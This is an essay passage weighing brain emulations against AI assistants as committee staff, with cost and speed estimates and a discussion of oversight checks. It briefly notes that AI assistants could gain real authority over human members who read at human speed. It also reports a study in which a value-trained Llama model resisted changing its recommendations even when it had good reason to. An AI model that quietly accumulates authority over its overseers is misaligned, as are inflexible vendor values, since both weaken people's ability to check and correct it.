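By the time anybody can emulate a human brain, committees will probably have had AI assistants for many years. AI systems can already read and summarise long records. Emulations may also be a very expensive way to do this work. One sceptical assessment from 2026 estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior human professional. By the same estimate, emulations on that hardware would run at no more than about five times human speed.

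These figures are rough and depend on current chips, but they would considerably change the case for emulated staff. At five times human speed, an aide would write 10,000 words a day, and one committee member could read everything 12 aides wrote. An aide would live through only 150 days in a 30-day month. But the emulated officials would run at the same speed, so the committee would have less need for emulated aides to keep up with them.

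The same objection applies to emulated officials. If AI can do the work better and for less, a government has little reason to appoint an emulation. It might still do so if it had banned more capable AI, or if its citizens insisted that only someone who had once been human could hold public authority. Under a ban, emulated staff might face little competition from AI, and most of the argument for them would still hold.

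Without a ban, much of the proposal could work with AI assistants in place of emulated ones. The committee could still hire opposing teams, agree on warnings that pause a decision, and keep its own access to the records. But its members would still read at human speed, so the assistants could gain real authority in the same way. The debate experiments are better evidence for this version, because they tested AI advisers.

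Emulated auditors might still be useful as a check on the AI. Park argues that an organisation that buys a commercial AI system also gets the vendor's values and can't fully change them with instructions. He tested versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training meant to instil such values, giving both the same 20 business decisions. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. If the committee and the official's office used assistants from the same vendor, both might overlook the same things.

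An emulated auditor's values would come mainly from a person's life, although whoever scanned the brain or ran the hardware could still influence them. A living auditor with AI tools could provide a similar check for far less money and without the moral problem of ending copies. Emulated staff would then be left with work that needs human judgement faster, or in larger amounts, than living people can supply it.
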